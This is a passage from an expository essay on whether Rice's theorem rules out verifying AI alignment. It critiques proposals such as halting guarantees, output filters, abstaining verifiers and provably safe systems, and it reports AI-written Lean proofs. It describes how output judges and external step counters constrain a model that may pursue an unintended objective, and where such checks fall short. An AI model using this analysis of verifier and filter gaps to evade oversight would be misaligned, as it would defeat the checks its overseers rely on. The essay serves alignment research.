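| *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* | Nontrivial, semantic; an accurate and trusted verifier | None | None |
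| Pérez-Acle | Observable behaviour; all programs; checkable evidence | None | None |

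## Claims that a restriction makes AI verifiable

Other researchers accept Rice's theorem but try to avoid it by dropping one of its conditions. Some consider only programs that always halt or that use limited memory, and others let the verifier abstain or require a proof with each program. The theorem then no longer rules out a verifier, but this does not show that one exists or that it would be fast enough to use.

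### Programs that always halt

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should always halt. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), makes the same argument. Both versions define alignment using a judge, an algorithm that approves or rejects a pair of input and output. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input.

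Melo and colleagues first sketch a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned. They take a machine M and an input i, and build a machine M′ that runs M on i. If M halts, M′ then computes a function that has the property. They state that if M runs forever, M′ computes a function without the property. But in that case M′ computes the empty function, so the sketch works only for properties that the empty function lacks.

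Whether alignment is such a property depends on the definition. If an aligned system must return an approved output on every input, `never` is misaligned and the sketch works. If it only has to avoid rejected outputs, `never` is aligned, and so is M′ whether or not M halts, so the sketch fails. Melo and colleagues seem to lean towards the second reading, since their examples of safe programs are ones that "halt immediately or only print approved statements". Case 2 of the earlier proof fixes the sketch for this reading by having M′ go on to return a rejected output and reversing the verdict. Their result is correct on either reading.

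They then claim that if a system always halts, its alignment and other nontrivial properties become decidable. This is true if every input has L bits, because we can run the system on all 2^L inputs and show each output to the judge. It is false if inputs can be any length. The earlier program `r` always halts, and if the judge approves only the output 1, an algorithm that decided whether `r` is aligned would decide the halting problem. Guaranteed halting does make misalignment semi-decidable, since we can try one input after another until the judge rejects an output.

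One mechanism Melo and colleagues suggest is a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps T, whatever the input. This is a stronger restriction than guaranteed halting. As with the earlier 300-step question, we need to check only finitely many cases if the judge also reads at most T symbols. Alignment is decidable here because the same limit T applies to every input. `r` has no such limit, because it runs for longer as t grows.

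The check may still take too long. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, in contrast to 2^1,000,000. A million computers, each running at the earlier rate of a billion checks per second, would need 38 years for 2^80 checks.

The journal version also proposes to make a system halt by penalising it for running:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with the running time t until it exceeds every possible reward. Melo and colleagues say that this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system actually maximises U. Their paper starts from the problem that a trained model may pursue an objective other than the one its designers specified. A counter outside the model that limits its running time would stop it whatever its objective.

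### Filtering the outputs

Melo and colleagues also describe a way to avoid verifying the model at all:

```
filtered(i):
    o = model(i)
    if judge(i, o) = "approve":
        return o
    return an output that the judge approves for i
```

The judge approves every output that `filtered` returns, whatever the model does. A verifier that only has to judge filtered programs can therefore always answer "yes", much as it could for programs that have passed a type checker. A type checker rejects some good programs, but if the model was already aligned, `filtered` computes the same function. Deciding whether the model was aligned still requires knowing whether the filter will ever replace an output, which is the original undecidable question.

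Melo and colleagues apply the filter only to models that always halt. This is necessary if `filtered` must return an output for every input. If it only has to avoid returning rejected outputs, the model doesn't have to halt, because `filtered` returns nothing when the model runs forever. An agent that runs for months can also have a filter on each action. Melo and colleagues worry that putting a model in a loop makes alignment undecidable, because the judge may never see a final output, but the judge can check a rule about single actions without one.

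The judge must always stop, and it must approve at least one output for every input, so that the last line of `filtered` can try outputs one by one until the judge approves one. The second condition, approving at least one output, is harder to meet when the rule is about a series of actions. Suppose a drone may land only on marked pads, and the judge approves every movement that is not a landing. The drone could fly so far that its battery cannot take it back to any pad, and then it will break the rule whatever it does. To prevent this, the judge would have to reject some earlier movement, which requires a model of the battery and the wind.

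If the outputs are programs, a judge that always stops and is always correct may not exist. Suppose a coding assistant must return only programs that square their input. The judge would have to decide whether any given program does this, which Rice's theorem rules out. It could approve only programs that come with a proof that they square their input, but it would then reject some correct programs.

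The judge can also enforce the wrong rule. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its raw output may be any number, so they replace numbers below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. This guarantees an output between 0 and 1, but the network can still return 0.99 for a picture of a dog. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also note that current filters for language models learn what to block from data, so there is no proof that the filters block everything they should.

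Melo and colleagues also propose building systems from components already proved aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment. Each operation then needs a proof that it preserves alignment. For example, two programs may each return only numbers from 0 to 99, but a program that adds their outputs can return 198. Melo and colleagues leave the application to language models for future work.

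### Verifiers that may abstain

A verifier can also avoid the theorem by answering "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, study what such a verifier must miss if it never gives a wrong verdict. Suppose that A is a verifier of this kind for the property "stops on every input", and that A itself always stops. Their basic construction is:

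```
unconfirmed():
    e = the index of this program
    if A(e) = "always stops":
        loop forever
    return 0
```

If A returned "always stops", the program would loop forever and the verdict would be wrong. So A does not return "always stops", and the program returns 0 and stops. A must therefore answer "don't know" about a program that does stop.

The previous paragraph proves that `unconfirmed` stops, assuming that A never errs. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system trusted if people make this assumption about it. Those people can prove that `unconfirmed` stops, but A can never confirm it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. A trusted system that is never wrong therefore cannot be an AGI in this sense.

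The full proof also covers verifiers that may run forever or use random bits. It uses a program G that takes a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. G first checks the record step by step, which always ends. If the record is genuine and ends with "always stops", G runs P on the same pair of inputs and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A never errs, G stops on every input, but no run of A can confirm this. If one did, then G, given its own text and the record of that run, would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible.

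The result does not show a general difference between people and machines. Because `unconfirmed` depends only on A, a second AI system that assumes A is reliable could confirm that `unconfirmed` stops. The second system would have its own `unconfirmed`, and so would a retrained version of A.

The 2025 paper covers halting and says that an extension like Rice's theorem should be possible. The 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proves the extension for verifiers that always stop. The proof requires that running A does not by itself give a program the property in question. For example, if the property concerns entering harmful states, A must not enter one while it runs. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues similarly requires its simulation to be harmless.

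Allowing some error does not remove the problem. Suppose a system always stops, either abstaining or giving an estimate within 0.25 of the probability that a randomised program halts. The 2026 version proves that any such system abstains on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99.

These proofs construct one program for each verifier and do not limit how well the verifier does on other programs. Panigrahy and Sharan note that it could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. Someone who offers an abstaining verifier therefore has to show how often it gives a verdict on the programs people want to run.

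### Programs that fit in the universe

Some people argue that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to programs that fit in the universe. They are right about decidability, since only finitely many program texts fit. If the programs also have at most M bits of memory, we can decide whether one halts by running it for 2^M steps, as before. The `misjudged` construction fails here because the program it builds has to run the verifier, which puts it outside the class if the verifier needs more than M bits.

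The argument leaves out the memory and time that checking requires. Melo and colleagues write that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one. But for halting, about twice the memory is enough, half for simulating the machine and half for counting its steps. Running time is a much bigger problem, because checking a machine with M bits of memory can take about 2^M steps, which is infeasible even for modest M.

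No general method can be much faster than running the program. To prove this, Panigrahy and Sharan consider whether a program halts within T steps. Suppose that A never gives a wrong answer to this question, and take a program that does the following:

```
late():
    e = the index of this program
    if A(e, T) = "does not halt within T steps":
        stop
    loop forever
```

Apart from running A, `late` takes a small fixed number of steps, c. If A returned "does not halt within T steps" after fewer than T − c steps, `late` would halt within T steps and A would be wrong. If A returned "halts within T steps", `late` would loop forever and A would also be wrong. A must therefore either run for almost T steps or abstain. Anyone who knows that A is never wrong can prove in a few lines that `late` does not halt within T steps, however large T is.

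In a reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. But PSPACE-hardness describes how the computation needed grows over an infinite family of systems and specifications, so it does not show that a particular system is hard to check.

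Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions. At a billion positions per second, checking them all would take about 3 × 10^27 years. Yet we can prove some facts about every position in one sentence. A bishop that starts on a white square never stands on a black one, because a diagonal move never changes the colour of its square. A proof about an AI system would need a similar shortcut, and the universe being finite does not provide one.

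### Systems designed for proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful computers run only programs that carry a proof of safety. This applies the earlier gatekeeper idea on a much larger scale. People write the safety specification with help from AI, while AI writes the program and the proof. A simple checker, which the AI must not write, then checks the proof. The paper cites a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath as an example. The AI that wrote the program doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it cannot make a false statement provable.

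Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model are too messy to verify easily. They hope AI will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

Supporters of this approach have a good answer to the halting problem. Nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design a system to be verifiable. CSER made a similar point against Alfonseca and colleagues. But the computers must then reject every program without a proof, including safe ones.

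Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proving safety is the only path to controllable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. They add that a computer has only finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

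This conclusion follows from the computer's finite number of states, not from the completeness theorem. By that theorem, a statement with no proof is false in some model, but that model need not describe the actual computer. For example, if ZF is consistent, the earlier program `cautious_square` squares every input, but ZF cannot prove that it does. A list of all the states that the computer can reach would either prove that it is safe or contain a violation, but the list may have 2^M entries. A system can therefore be safe, with no flaw for an attacker to find, even though nobody will ever be able to write down a proof.

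Critics also object that proofs apply to symbols and that we lack specifications of the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine an AI that designs molecules only if they are provably safe for humans. To state this requirement, we would need a formal definition of harm and a model of the human body that can predict the effects of a new molecule. Nobody has such a model, and it would also be hard to measure a real body precisely enough to use one. We would also have to show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing faults or hidden parts.

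We can write narrower specifications, such as "never makes a DNA sequence on this list". A proof of this would be useful, but it would not protect against a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with well-defined goals, such as making it impossible to enter a computer system without valid credentials. Meeting that goal would not keep out a thief with a stolen password, because the password is still valid. Tegmark and Omohundro also list several of the physical difficulties as open problems, including how to bound the errors in a model of a machine and how to detect tampering.

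The objection is strong against guarantees about what will happen in the world but much weaker against guarantees about software. It is independent of Rice's theorem, because even a perfect verifier would need a specification.

### Proofs written by AI

In 2023 AI could not yet write verified software on the scale that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind. By 2026 it was producing proofs about software that people use. One example is zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, had the AI model Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with little human guidance. Claude then proved the following:

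> For any data smaller than 1 GiB and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

The number of possible files below this size has about 2.6 billion digits, so testing all of them is impossible. The size limit comes from the proof, which uses a countdown much like `left` in the earlier program `climb`. Rice's theorem does not rule out this proof, because the statement is about one particular pair of programs.

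The statement also does not show that the compressed file is any smaller, because two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy it.

In April 2026, a Claude agent looked for bugs in this version of zlib by running it more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the agent found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. The ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs, crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes of data. The other bug was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

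AI has made such proofs much faster to write. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes how Paraskevopoulou used Claude to prove that one step of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The proof has 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). A comparable proof took several months by hand. Claude saved some of the time by using that older proof as a template, but no person wrote any of the new proof's code.

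*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a way to verify cryptographic code written in Rust. Tools translate the code into Lean, AI systems write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them. The kernel can't catch errors in the translation, so the translation tools must also be correct. Signal Shot, a larger project of this kind, aims to verify the messaging service Signal's protocol and Rust code. Lean FRO (2026) lists Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation as a partner.

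Verified software is still unusual. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao wrote in May 2026 that it remained too expensive for most production use. If the cost keeps falling, developers could prove many more facts about particular programs. Rice's theorem would still hold, because an AI that searches for proofs is also an algorithm. The programs in these examples are conventional software with precise specifications, not neural networks, and none of the proofs is about a property like "harmless".

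### Gains and remaining work

The table lists the condition that each approach gives up. The approach in the last row gives up none, because the theorem does not apply to a single program.

| Condition given up | What becomes possible | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Programs may run forever | Finding any misaligned system by trying inputs; deciding alignment if inputs have a fixed size | That inputs or running times have a common limit, and that the check is affordable |
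| The verifier must judge the program unchanged | A filter that makes every output acceptable to the judge | That the judge always stops, enforces the right rule and always has something to approve |
| The verifier must answer for every program | A verifier that is never wrong | That it gives a verdict on the programs people want to run |
| Memory is unlimited | Deciding whether a program halts by counting steps | That a shortcut exists, and that the system cannot obtain more memory |
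| Programs need no proof | Accepting only programs that meet a specification | That the specification captures what people want, and that the real machine matches the model |
| None: one program at a time | A proof about that program, which AI can now often write | That the code outside the proof is correct, including any translation and the runtime |
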